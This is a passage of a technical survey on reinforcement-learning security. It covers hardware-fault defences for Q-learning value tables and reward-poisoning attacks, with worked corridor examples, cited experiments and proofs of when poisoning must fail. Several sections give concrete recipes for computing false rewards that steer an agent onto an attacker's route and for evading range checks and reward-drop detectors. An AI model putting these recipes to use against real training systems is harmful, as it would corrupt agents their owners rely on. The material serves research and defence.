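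Keeping the three copies in software is practical. The table grows from 256 to 768 bytes, choosing an action takes 2.7 times as long, and a learning step takes about three times as long. On the test chip, choosing an action still took only about 0.14 milliseconds. Tripling the hardware adds a much greater burden. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, estimated that carrying redundant hardware instead of using lower-overhead software checks would reduce how far two drones could fly safely, because of the extra weight and power consumption. The reduction was 9.3% for one drone and 87.8% for the other, a DJI Spark.

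### Why a false reward gets through

The three copies protect stored values but not the reward, which Slooff and colleagues' program reads once and uses to update all three. Suppose the agent in the corridor bumps into the wall while exploring, and a glitch changes the reward from 0 to 2.123, as some glitches did on the test chip. The update sets the value in each copy to 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × (2.123 + 0.729) = 1.79. Because all three copies hold the same wrong value, the vote can't correct it, and the agent needs 16 more bumps before it prefers right again.

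Slooff and colleagues inferred this weakness from the program and did not test it on the chip. The same logic applies to an attacker who never touches the hardware. Reading the reward three times might catch a brief glitch, but if the reward is already false when it reaches the agent, all three readings will be the same. An infinite or NaN reward would do less lasting damage, because the vote would reset the entry to 0.

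### Checking the range of stored values

A defence that needs fewer resources is to check whether the stored values are plausible. Wan and colleagues record the lowest and highest weights in each layer of a trained neural network and widen this range by 10%. If a weight later falls outside the range, the program skips the calculations that use it. Skipping them does little harm in a neural network, because most weights are close to zero.

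In tests that flipped random bits in the weights, the check roughly doubled the agent's success rate on a grid and increased the distance a simulated drone flew before crashing by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time. In the 2022 study, where several agents share one policy, Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 3.3 times on the grid and 1.4 times for drones.

These gains may not carry over to value tables. In the grid experiments, the network's weights ranged from −3.75 to about 4.06, but Wan and colleagues show table entries ranging from −8 to 7.625, so a range check on the table would have to accept many more false values. The program would also need a replacement value for each rejected entry, since setting a Q-value to zero can change the route.

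An attacker can also evade a range check by choosing a false value within the limit. In the corridor, no correct value exceeds 1, so a limit of 1.1 would catch a false value of 5. It would miss an attacker who raises the value of moving left in cell 1 to 0.9, which is enough to trap an agent that has stopped learning. Range checks work against random faults because the most harmful ones tend to produce very large numbers.

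The number format can also limit the damage. Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit formats for the drone's network, and the one with the narrowest range withstood bit flips best. Its range still covered all the correct weights, but a flipped bit could not change them as much.

### Rejecting infinity and NaN

Non-finite values are the ones that learning rarely repairs, so an obvious remedy is to refuse to store them. Slooff and colleagues proposed a check that does this but did not test it. They point out that it would let finite errors through and that an attacker could glitch the check itself.

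The available evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning and from accidental faults. *Orion* (2026) describes a system for training language models on Apple's Neural Engine, a chip for machine learning. An earlier system always failed with NaN at the second training step. Orion replaces NaN with 0 and infinities with ±65,504. With two other repairs, this allowed 1,000 steps without a NaN. It is unclear how much the replacement contributed on its own.

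An agent that catches a non-finite value before storing it in its value table can discard the update and keep the old entry, losing one experience. This is easier than the options in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image recognition. That paper detects infinity and NaN but does not try to repair them with range limits. It assumes that the system can repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

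If a false value is already in the table, how quickly the agent recovers depends on the value that replaces it. In the corridor, replacing an infinite entry for moving left in cell 1 with 65,504 would leave the agent bumping into the wall 221 times. Replacing it with 1, the highest correct value in the table, would reduce this to five.

A check for infinity and NaN alone would also miss very large finite numbers. *ATTNChecker* (2024), which deals with faults in the training of language models, calls these "near-INF" values and identifies them by a threshold. A program that uses a threshold must also reject NaN. If it only tests whether a value is too large, NaN will pass, because that comparison is false for NaN. The program can instead test whether the value is within the limits and reject it if the result is false.

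### Exploring more after a drop in reward

Wan and colleagues also propose a defence for agents that are still learning. If the reward falls by more than 25% within 50 episodes, the program assumes that a fault has occurred and raises the exploration rate:

new ε = old ε + k · d · min(1, t/T)

Here d is the drop in reward as a fraction of the maximum reward, t is the episode in which the fault occurred, and T is the number of episodes that training normally takes to reach its final, low exploration rate. The constant k is 0.8 for tables and 0.4 for neural networks. If the reward of an agent with a table drops by half of the maximum late in training, ε rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Early in training the increase is smaller, because the agent is still exploring a lot.

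The researchers tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with 1,000 training episodes. In the most severe test, they flipped 1% of the bits in the value table, 32 in all. Wan and colleagues report these success rates after training:

| Episode in which the fault occurred | Normal exploration | Increased exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 700–800 | 51% | 90% |
| 800–900 | 35% | 70% |
| 900–1,000 | 30% | 40% |

The gain is smallest for faults that occur latest, probably because the agent has fewer than 100 episodes left and may need up to 50 of them to detect the drop. For bits that remain stuck at 0 or 1, the program instead returns ε to its initial value and lowers it more slowly than before. This reduced the harm by only about 10%.

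As the corridor shows, extra exploration can help because it makes the agent retry actions that it has come to underrate. It would not remove an infinite value, though the experiment could not test this because an 8-bit table cannot hold one. Extra exploration is also riskier outside a simulator, where a robot that suddenly moves at random may hit something.

Restoring a saved copy of the policy avoids the random moves and also removes infinite values. In the system with several agents, Wan and colleagues have a central server save the shared policy regularly. An agent whose reward drops receives the saved copy, and if more than half of the agents are affected, the server itself returns to that copy. The agents' success rate on the grid stayed above 96%. However, the copy must have been saved before the fault occurred, and the program waits 50 episodes before it concludes that there was a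 fault.

*BERRY* (2023) trains agents with bit errors in memory so that the policy learns to tolerate them. It aims to let robots save energy by running their chips at low voltage, which causes random errors, but an attacker's changes may not resemble these errors.

Increased exploration and saved copies both depend on a visible drop in reward. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) tested how well reward curves reveal faults in the data that pass between a simulated environment and the program that trains the agent. Checking whether the reward had risen by a set amount during training caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless every value was wrong. Most of the faults it missed did little harm to the final policy, but an attacker can look for the missed faults that do more harm.

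The check is even less reliable when the rewards themselves are false. In two of the tasks, all normal rewards are zero or negative, so when Gou and Lu replaced every reward with 0, the training log showed a perfect score even though the agents performed very badly. A program that waits for the reward to drop would not have reacted.

Gou and Lu had more success keeping two separate records, one of what the environment sent and one of what the training program received. Comparing the records step by step revealed the fault in all 585 faulty runs, including those with altered rewards. On one task, the method added about 3% to the training time. The comparison took place after training, so it detected the faults without preventing them. It also cannot detect a reward that was already false when the environment sent it, because both records contain the same number.

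## How can false rewards teach an agent the attacker's route?

An attacker who controls only the rewards has to change the value table indirectly, by choosing rewards that make the agent's ordinary updates produce the wrong values. A *fixed attack* sets the false reward for each move in advance, while an *adaptive attack* chooses each false reward after looking at what the agent has learned so far.

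### Working backwards from the table to the rewards

The rule that links rewards and Q-values in a correct table is the *Bellman equation*. Agents use it to get from rewards to values, but it also works in the other direction:

reward for a move = Q-value of the move − γ × best Q-value in the next cell

An attacker can therefore choose any value table and calculate the rewards that would produce it. If a move can lead to several cells, the formula uses the average of their best values, so the attacker also has to know how likely the move is to lead to each cell.

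The fixed attack in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* starts from the correct table. In each cell that matters to the attacker, it raises the entries for the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the other entries by the same amount, where Δ is the *attack limit*, the largest change the attacker may make to any single reward. A reward depends on one entry and on γ times another, so changing each entry by at most Δ/(1 + γ) changes the reward by at most Δ.

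Suppose that Δ is 0.1 and the attacker wants the agent in the corridor to go left in cell 1, into the wall. The other cells do not matter. With γ = 0.9, the attacker shifts the two entries for cell 1 by 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, and then works out the rewards:

| Move | Correct value | Value the attacker wants | 0.9 × best value in next cell | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.703 | +0.078 |
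| Cell 1, right | 0.81 | 0.757 | 0.81 | −0.053 |
| Cell 2, left | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.703 | +0.026 |
| Cell 2, right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 3, left | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 1 | none (goal) | 0 |

An agent that learns from these rewards learns a value of 0.782 for moving left in cell 1 and 0.757 for moving right. It therefore keeps moving left into the wall and collects 0.078 each time. Repeated forever, that reward has a discounted value of 0.078/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.78. If the agent starts in cell 2 or 3, it still walks to the goal.

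The construction is simple, but it changes more rewards than it needs to. The reward of 0.026 for going left in cell 2 only restores that entry to its old value, because the value of cell 1 is now slightly lower. Without this reward, the entry would be 0.703, still far below the 0.9 for going right. The attacker could also leave every other reward unchanged and give 0.082 for each bump, since 0.082/(1 − 0.9) = 0.82 is more than 0.81.

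### Why convergence is no sign of health

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already studied how fixed attacks affect Q-learning. They use costs that the agent minimises instead of rewards that it maximises, but the mathematics is the same. They proved that if the false costs are bounded and consistent, Q-learning converges under the usual conditions to the value table that is correct for those costs. Watkins and Dayan's theorem also implies this.

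The proof relies on a property of the Bellman equation. Applying the equation to two different value tables reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. The rewards cancel out of this comparison, so the property still holds when the rewards are false.

An engineer therefore can't tell from settled values whether the rewards were true. The reward log may not help either. Without an attack, the agent in the corridor earns 1 per episode. If episodes end after 100 moves, the agent that bumps into the wall appears to earn 7.8, so the attack looks like a large improvement.

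Huang and Zhu also give an exact test for whether false costs produce a given target policy. The attacker first calculates each state's value when the agent always follows the target policy. The attack works if, in every state, taking any other action once and then returning to the target policy would be worse. In the corridor, bumping forever is worth 0.782, while going right once from cell 1 and then continuing to the goal is worth 0.757.

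The test also shows that an attacker can change what the agent does in one place by altering the rewards somewhere else. If each bump in cell 1 gives a reward of 0.13, cell 1 has a value of 1.3. Going left then has a value of 1.17 in cell 2 and 1.053 in cell 3. The value in cell 3 is higher than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent that has learned these values turns back right next to the goal, although the attacker has not altered any reward in cell 3.

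Huang and Zhu illustrate this with a simplified hydroelectric reservoir, in which the agent opens or shuts a valve at three water levels. The best policy opens the valve at the high and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants the valve shut at the high level, which risks an overflow, and open at the low level. The attacker only needs to falsify the costs at the high level, whatever the true costs at the other levels. For example, the attacker can report a very high cost there when the valve is shut and an even higher one when it is open. The agent then shuts the valve at the high level and opens it at the other two to keep the reservoir from filling.

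### Choosing each reward from the agent's current table

A fixed attack has to wait until the agent happens to try the right moves. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* also introduces the *Fast Adaptive Attack*, which shortens this wait. Its attacker knows the environment and the learning rule, and reads the agent's value table at every step.

Each time the agent moves, the attacker calculates what the update would do without interference. If the agent took the action that the attacker wants in that cell, the attacker adds just enough reward to put that action's entry slightly above the others. If the agent took a different action, the attacker subtracts just enough to put that action's entry slightly below the wanted one. If the update would produce the attacker's ranking anyway, the attacker does nothing. The update multiplies the reward by the learning rate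 α, so to shift an entry by some amount, the attacker must change the reward by that amount divided by α.

Suppose that the agent in the corridor has the correct table, learns with α = 0.5 and starts each episode in cell 1. The attacker wants it to go left there, by a margin of 0.01. When the agent goes right, the attacker needs to lower the entry for right from 0.81 to 0.719, which would take a change of −0.182 to the reward. If the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.1, it subtracts 0.1, and the entry falls to 0.76. The same change on the next two trips lowers the entry to 0.735 and then 0.7225. After these three trips, left has the higher value, at 0.729. To keep left ahead by 0.01, the attacker adds 0.08 to the reward for the agent's first bump into the wall and about 0.073 for each later one.

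The fixed attack with the same limit takes much longer. It subtracts only 0.053 from the reward for going right, so the table's value for that move levels off at 0.757 and never drops below 0.729. The agent also has to learn that bumping is rewarded, and it bumps only when it explores. Four bumps are enough, but at an exploration rate of 0.1 the agent needs about 80 moves from cell 1 to make them.

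If the attacker wants the agent to take particular actions in several cells, the agent has to visit all of those cells. The Fast Adaptive Attack handles these *target states* one at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start. The attacker temporarily teaches the agent, in the cells along the way, to take the shortest path to the current target state. Once the agent has learned the target action there, the attacker moves on to the next target state while preserving what the agent learned in the earlier ones.

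The order in which the attacker teaches the target states matters because an agent that has learned the target action in one state can be kept from reaching another. The paper's main example is a chain of five states with the goal at the right end. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should walk into the wall. If the attacker taught "right" in the second state first, the agent would turn round there and reach the leftmost state only by exploring. The attacker avoids this by starting with the farthest state.

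The same move now earns different rewards at different times, which a defender could notice in a task where each move should always earn the same reward. A fixed attack doesn't give the attacker this problem, because its rewards are consistent.

### Why a fixed attack can take exponentially long

In the five-state chain, each episode starts in the cell next to the goal, so an agent that has learned to go right reaches the goal in one move and starts again. At an exploration rate of 0.1, it goes left about once in twenty moves. The attacker can't teach it anything in the leftmost cell until it has moved three cells to the left, which takes 8,040 moves on average. With one more cell it would take about 153,000 moves, and every further cell multiplies the time by about 19.

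A fixed attacker cannot solve this by rewarding the agent for going left. Such a reward would draw the agent to the leftmost cell, but also keep it going left in the middle cells, where the target policy requires it to go right. An adaptive attacker can reward left moves at first and stop later.

The disadvantage of fixed attacks therefore depends on the target policy. If the attacker cared only about the leftmost cell, a fixed attack could reward every left move and bring the agent there quickly.

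For the Fast Adaptive Attack, the paper proves that the number of steps grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. The result for grids requires that:

- the attack limit is large enough that the attacker never has to settle for a smaller change than planned
- the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states
- the maximum length of an episode grows no faster than in proportion to the number of states.

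The second condition is necessary for the proof because the bound includes a factor of (number of actions / ε) for every target state. On a grid with four moves and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies that part of the bound by 40. The factor covers the case where a finished target state sends the agent away from the next one, so that the agent can get past only by a random move. The proof doesn't use the fact that the attack begins with the farthest state, so the bound is probably much higher than the actual time. In the chain, every cell is a target state, which violates the second condition, but the measured time grew only in proportion to the chain's length.

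### Experiments on chains and a grid

The experiments in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* used Q-learning agents that started with a table of zeros, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Every move cost 0.1, and reaching the goal earned 1. The researchers counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent's table did not yet produce the target policy. On the five-state chain, they report these averages over 1,000 runs:

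| Attack | Attack limit Δ | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, improved by training | 1 | 13 |

The fixed attack's figure is close to the 8,040 moves a right-going agent needs to reach the leftmost cell, so most of the delay probably comes from waiting for the agent to get there.

The table compares attacks with different limits, and a limit of Δ = 1 is large enough for the attacker to fake or cancel the whole reward for reaching the goal. But larger limits helped fixed attacks only a little, even when the researchers used machine learning to find the best ones, so the gap at Δ = 1 is mostly due to adaptation. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were only as good as fixed ones. An attacker with such a small limit can rarely reverse a ranking in one visit, which makes it hard to steer the agent.

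The researchers also varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2. The time the best fixed attack needed grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length.

The improved attack in the last row of the table also uses reinforcement learning. The attacker trains a second agent, which observes the victim's value table and latest move and chooses how to change the reward. The researchers used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. On its own, TD3 never achieved all the target actions in any of four test tasks. It succeeded only in some states, probably those the victim visited often. It worked much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned corrections to it.

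The attacker first practised on a copy of the victim and its environment for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or five million steps in total. After this training, it may need only 13 steps against the real victim.

The last two test tasks used a 10 × 10 grid. In the first, the target actions formed a path that began in the top left corner, the cell farthest from the start. Once the attack had led the agent there, the target actions took it to the remaining target states, and training improved the attack very little. In the second, the corner lay in the middle of the path, which made it an inconvenient place for the Fast Adaptive Attack to start. That attack took about 1,000 steps, and the trained version took about 500. The grid experiments compared only adaptive attacks, so the evidence that they are much faster than fixed ones comes from chains, where the difference is likely to be especially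 large.

### When the attacker does not know the learning algorithm

The Fast Adaptive Attack requires access to the agent's table, which a real attacker will often lack. A fixed attack depends only on the environment, so it doesn't need the table. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, use this to attack agents whose learning algorithm is unknown. Their attacker knows the environment and assumes only that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. If the false rewards make the target policy the best one by a clear margin, any such agent will deviate from that policy less and less often.

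Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker can check the margin by comparing the target policy only with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, this takes 9 comparisons, while comparing it with every other policy would take 511.

Rakhsha and colleagues also found a way to make the average change to the rewards shrink over time. In the corridor, the fixed attack gives the agent a reward of 0.078 for every bump, so the attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as the agent keeps learning. Their alternative leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and makes all the other actions look worse. Bumping then earns nothing, as it did before the attack, and the attacker has to subtract slightly more than 0.81 from the reward for going right from cell 1. This change is about ten times as large as the largest one in the fixed attack, but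 the attacker makes it only when the agent takes a non-target action.

An agent with a constant exploration rate keeps departing from the attacker's route, so it does not satisfy their assumption. At ε = 0.1, it would still go right on one in twenty moves from cell 1, and the attack would cost about 0.041 per move there on average. That is roughly half the earlier fixed attack's 0.077, but it would not fall over time.

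Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a four-state chain and a nine-state task modelled on navigation. Each state in both tasks had two actions. An action had its intended effect with probability 0.9 and otherwise moved the agent to a random state. The agent used UCRL, an algorithm that assumes that actions have high value until it has tried them often enough.

Results averaged over 20 runs were similar in both tasks. When the attacker altered only the rewards for other actions, the agent learned to follow the target policy and the average cost fell over time. When the attacker also altered the rewards for target actions, the individual changes could be much smaller, but the total cost kept growing in proportion to time. An attacker who wants to avoid large, conspicuous changes may still prefer the second method.

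Calculating the false rewards took about 0.01 seconds or less for the four-state chain and less than a second for a similar chain with 100 states. Rakhsha and colleagues also considered an attacker who changes where moves lead instead of what they earn. These attacks were harder to calculate and not always possible. In the four-state chain, none could give the target policy a margin of more than 0.85, whereas false rewards could produce any margin if the changes to the rewards were large enough. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the analysis to an attacker who can change both the rewards and where moves lead.

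### When the attacker does not know the environment either

An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot calculate the false rewards in advance. In the U2 attack from *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker gets the missing information from the victims. The attack assumes that many agents learn the same task one after another, as the autopilots of a fleet of vehicles might. The attacker sees their states, actions and true rewards but not their inner workings.

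For the first few agents, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. No action is then better than another, but an agent that is guaranteed to find a good policy still has to try each one often enough to rule out that it is slightly better than the rest. If the agent neglected an action, it could not tell whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and it would choose badly in one of the two cases. The agent therefore explores the whole environment, and the attacker records what happens.

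The attacker uses these notes to work out which environments are still plausible, then chooses false rewards that would enforce the target policy in all of them. As in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker alters only the rewards for actions that the target policy doesn't choose. All the remaining agents receive these false rewards.

The paper proves that with enough agents and enough steps per agent, the average cost of this attack also approaches zero. While attacking, U2's cost per altered reward is at most a chosen amount m higher than that of an attacker who knew the environment from the start. Efficient learning helps the attacker, because the faster an agent finds the best policy, the sooner it follows the target policy.

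The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantee may require a very large amount of data. For example, a task might have only three states and two actions, with true rewards that differ by up to 1 and noise of similar size. With γ = 0.9, m = 0.1 and 1,000 agents, the rule for when to stop exploring would then require about 1.5 billion observations of every action in every state for the guarantee to hold with at least 80% probability. An attacker could presumably succeed with far fewer, but the theorem would not apply. The early agents would also fail at their task, which might alert the owner of the fleet before the real attack began.

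Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, point out that it is difficult to decide when to switch from exploring to attacking, so their attacker does both at once. Like the fixed attack, it is based on a value table in which the target actions have the highest values, and on rewards that fit this table through the Bellman equation. It adjusts the rewards a little after each observed move instead of solving for them all at once, trying to keep the changes small. It doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

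This attacker can also falsify the cell the agent believes it has reached. With some probability, the attacker replaces the true next cell with one drawn at random from all the cells the move could have led to. It therefore needs a list of these cells, which Li and colleagues suggest it could compile by watching the agent.

Restricting the replacements to possible cells makes the attack harder to notice but limits what it can do. In the corridor, each move leads to only one cell, so there is nothing to replace it with. On slippery Frozen Lake, a move from a cell that isn't on the edge leads to one of three cells with equal probability, so drawing one of them at random changes nothing on average. In both cases, the attack depends almost entirely on false rewards. Li and colleagues report that the combined attack was effective in a maze.

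Other attacks on unknown environments have less theory behind them. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) proposes one for agents that use neural networks. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimate the environment from samples, then attack as if the estimate were correct. They prove that their attack succeeds on vulnerable tasks with little total change to the rewards if the attacker knows the environment, but their evidence for the version that relies on estimates is mainly experimental.

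## When is it impossible to redirect an agent with false rewards?

If an attacker can change each reward only slightly, the agent may learn the right route anyway, however long the attack lasts. In the corridor, an attacker who wants the agent to go left in cell 1 is sure to fail if the attack limit Δ is below about 0.004, and a fixed attack is sure to work if Δ is above about 0.077. Both numbers follow from how much false rewards can change a Q-value.

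### How errors accumulate

The attacker can falsify every reward that counts towards a Q-value. If the attacker raises each reward by Δ, the first adds an error of Δ, the second γΔ, the third γ²Δ, and so on, for a total of Δ/(1 − γ). False rewards can therefore shift a Q-value by up to ten times the attack limit when γ = 0.9, and up to a hundred times when γ = 0.99.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* proves that no attack can do more than this in the long run, even if the attacker keeps changing the false rewards. The proof compares the victim with two hypothetical agents that make the same moves. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. A higher reward, or a higher value in the next cell, never makes an updated entry lower. So if all three agents start with the same table, the victim's entries always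 stay between those of the other two. Those two receive consistent rewards, so their tables converge, and neither ends up more than Δ/(1 − γ) away from the correct values. The victim's table may never converge, but its entries end up within the same distance of the correct values.

The proof holds only under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge. With a constant learning rate and random outcomes, Q-values fluctuate even without an attacker, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

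### The limits

To reverse the order of two actions, an attacker can raise one entry and lower the other. Each can move by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so a value gap of more than 2Δ/(1 − γ) survives any attack. The fixed attack described earlier shifts the two entries by Δ/(1 + γ) each, so it reverses any gap smaller than 2Δ/(1 + γ). Solving for Δ gives three limits:

- **Below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in the table**, the agent eventually learns the best policy.
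- **Below (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse**, the agent eventually always departs from the target policy somewhere, though it may not follow the best policy either.
- **Above (1 + γ)/2 times that same largest gap**, the fixed attack succeeds.

In the corridor, the smallest gap in the table is 0.081, in cell 1. It is also the only gap that matters to an attacker who wants the agent to go left in cell 1, so the first two limits are both 0.05 × 0.081 ≈ 0.004. The third is 0.95 × 0.081 ≈ 0.077. If the attacker also wants the agent to go left in cell 3, where the gap is 0.19, the second limit rises to 0.0095 and the third to 0.18. With a Δ between 0.004 and 0.0095, this attacker might reverse the agent's choice in cell 1 but could not reverse it in both cells.

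The third limit is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the second. This factor is 3 for γ = 0.5, 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. It is so large because the two calculations make opposite assumptions about the attacker. For γ = 0.9, the second limit assumes that the attacker can close a gap of 20Δ, as if endless false rewards could help one move and hurt the other at the same time. But both moves soon lead to the same cells. The fixed attack closes a gap of only about 1.05Δ, because it keeps its changes to the entries small enough to stay within the attack limit in any environment.

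The Fast Adaptive Attack has a fourth limit, above which it can always make the full planned change. The paper found this limit by simulation. In the paper's five-state chain, the two lowest limits are both 0.0069, the limit for the fixed attack is 0.132, and the limit for the Fast Adaptive Attack is 1.

### What happens between the limits

The general theory doesn't cover the range between the second and third limits. In tests on the chain, both fixed and adaptive attacks still worked at Δ = 0.1, below the limit of 0.132. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, so they don't prove that the attacks would keep working indefinitely. The tests didn't include smaller values of Δ, which make up most of the range.

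In the corridor, an agent that walks from cell 1 to the goal collects three rewards, so false rewards can lower the value of going right by at most 2.71Δ. If the agent bumps into the wall first, it collects four, so false rewards can raise the value of going left by at most 3.44Δ. Together these changes can close the gap of 0.081 between the two values only if Δ is at least 0.013, about three times the general limit.

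When Δ is slightly above 0.013, an adaptive attacker can make the agent move the wrong way but can't keep it doing so. Suppose Δ is 0.02, α is 0.5 and the agent starts each episode in cell 1. The attacker adds 0.02 to every reward until the entries for cell 1 settle at 0.798 for left and 0.864 for right. It then subtracts 0.02 from every reward for moving right. Each trip to the goal lowers the entry for right, while the entry for left doesn't change because the agent isn't trying that move. After four trips, the entry for right has fallen to 0.792, so the agent moves left and bumps into the wall. The bump lowers the entry for left to 0.768, so the agent goes right again.

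To keep the agent at the wall, the attacker has to make the bumps themselves worth more than going right. Bumping forever is worth at most 10Δ and going right is worth at least 0.81 − 2.71Δ, which are equal at Δ ≈ 0.064. If Δ is above this value, a suitable fixed attack works. If it is below, even an adaptive attack can't keep the agent there permanently.

| Attack limit Δ | What the attacker can do in cell 1 |
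|---|---|
| Below 0.013 | Nothing lasting |
| 0.013 to 0.064 | Make the agent bump into the wall now and then |
| Above 0.064 | Keep the agent at the wall, except when it explores |

For larger tasks, a computer can find the smallest fixed attack. If the target policy specifies one action in every state, Huang and Zhu's exact conditions are linear in the false rewards, so finding this attack is an easy optimisation problem. The smallest adaptive attack is harder to find, because what the agent learns then depends on the order of events.

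### The robust region

Huang and Zhu had already derived the factor 1/(1 − γ) for attacks with consistent false costs. They define a *robust region* around the true costs, within which false costs cannot make the agent learn the target policy. The region's radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the correct value table to the nearest table that produces that policy. In the corridor, the nearest table that sends the agent left in cell 1 shifts both entries by 0.0405, so the radius is about 0.004, the same as the limit above. The later proof extended this guarantee to attackers who give the same move different rewards at different times.

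Each target policy has its own robust region. Huang and Zhu point out that an attacker who can calculate the regions may switch to a target with a smaller one. In the corridor, for example, the radius for "left in cell 3" is 0.0095, more than twice the radius for "left in cell 1". A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target has to plan for the smallest region.

Sometimes an attacker who can falsify rewards in only some states cannot redirect the agent, however large the changes. Suppose the attacker can falsify rewards only in cell 3 and wants the agent to go left in cell 1. Going left there bumps the agent into the wall and still earns nothing, but the agent can always go right and come back, which also earns nothing. The attacker can make the two moves equally good by removing the reward for reaching the goal, but cannot make left better. Huang and Zhu give a test for such cases that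 uses only the discount factor and the probabilities of where each move leads to identify sets of states from which the attacker can impose a target policy, whatever the true costs are.

### When false rewards must look plausible

Many systems could reject rewards outside the known range of genuine ones. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who must keep every reward between 0 and 1. The attacker also interferes only when the agent departs from the target policy, so that the average amount of tampering keeps shrinking, as in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues.

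Their counterexample amounts to two rooms, A and B, in which the agent makes two moves per episode. Staying in A earns a reward of 0.25, staying in B earns 0.6, and switching rooms earns 1, with no discounting. The attacker wants the agent to always stay in its current room.

An agent that starts in A and stays there twice earns 0.5. The attacker can reduce the reward for switching from A to B to 0, but an agent that switches and then stays in B still earns 0.6, so switching remains the better choice. The attacker may not change the reward for staying in B, because the target policy requires the agent to stay there. If rewards could be negative, a false reward of −0.2 for switching would be enough, since the agent would then earn only 0.4 by switching.

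Swapping the agent's actions doesn't work here either. When the agent tries to leave A, the attacker can make it stay, but then it earns 0.25 twice, as much as under the target policy. The attacker can't make leaving look worse than that, because staying is already the worst action in A. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* likewise guarantees success only for certain target policies. For others, its attack may fail, or the number of actions it has to change may keep growing in proportion to time.

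Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change both the agent's rewards and its actions always succeeds. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker makes it carry out the target action and reports a reward of 0. Every other action then leads to the same place as the target action but earns nothing. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment. Against learners that improve at the best possible rate, the total amount of tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so an attack on a hundred times as many episodes requires about ten times as much tampering.

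The impossibility result rules out only attacks that require little total manipulation. If the attacker in the two-room example keeps changing rewards indefinitely, it can raise the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to 1 and cut the reward for switching to 0. Staying twice then earns 2, while switching leads to only 0.6. Similarly, a reward of 0.082 for each bump in the corridor keeps the agent at the wall while staying within the normal range of 0 to 1.

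### When states share features

An attacker can make one move in a value table look worse without affecting any other. This may be impossible if the agent estimates many Q-values from the same few features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study *linear Markov decision processes*, in which each state-action pair has d features, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of those features.

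For example, a robot might choose between slow, medium and fast, and estimate the reward as a constant plus some multiple of its speed. If medium is exactly halfway between the other two speeds, its estimated reward is always the average of theirs, so it can tie with them but never beat both. An attacker who wants the robot to drive at medium speed cannot make medium look best with any false rewards that fit this model.

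Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They look for the false reward weights that give the target policy the largest possible lead, ε, under three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the Q-value of the target action is at least ε higher than that of any other action.
2. The rewards for the target actions in those states stay as they are.
3. The weights for each step of the episode, treated as a vector, are no longer than √d, which keeps the false rewards from becoming arbitrarily large.

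This is a convex *quadratic program* (the third condition contains squares), which standard software solves reliably. If the largest lead, ε*, is positive, the task is vulnerable. A suitable attack then makes any learner whose average loss shrinks towards zero follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, and the attack's average cost also shrinks towards zero. If ε* is zero or negative, no attack can guarantee this, and the task counts as intrinsically robust. In the example with three speeds, ε* is 0.

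The proof that a positive ε* is enough has the attacker use the false weights whenever the agent departs from the target policy. Each such episode adds at least ε* to the agent's loss compared with following the policy, so the number of these episodes is at most the agent's total loss divided by ε*. The total loss grows more slowly than the total number of episodes, so the cost of the attack does too.

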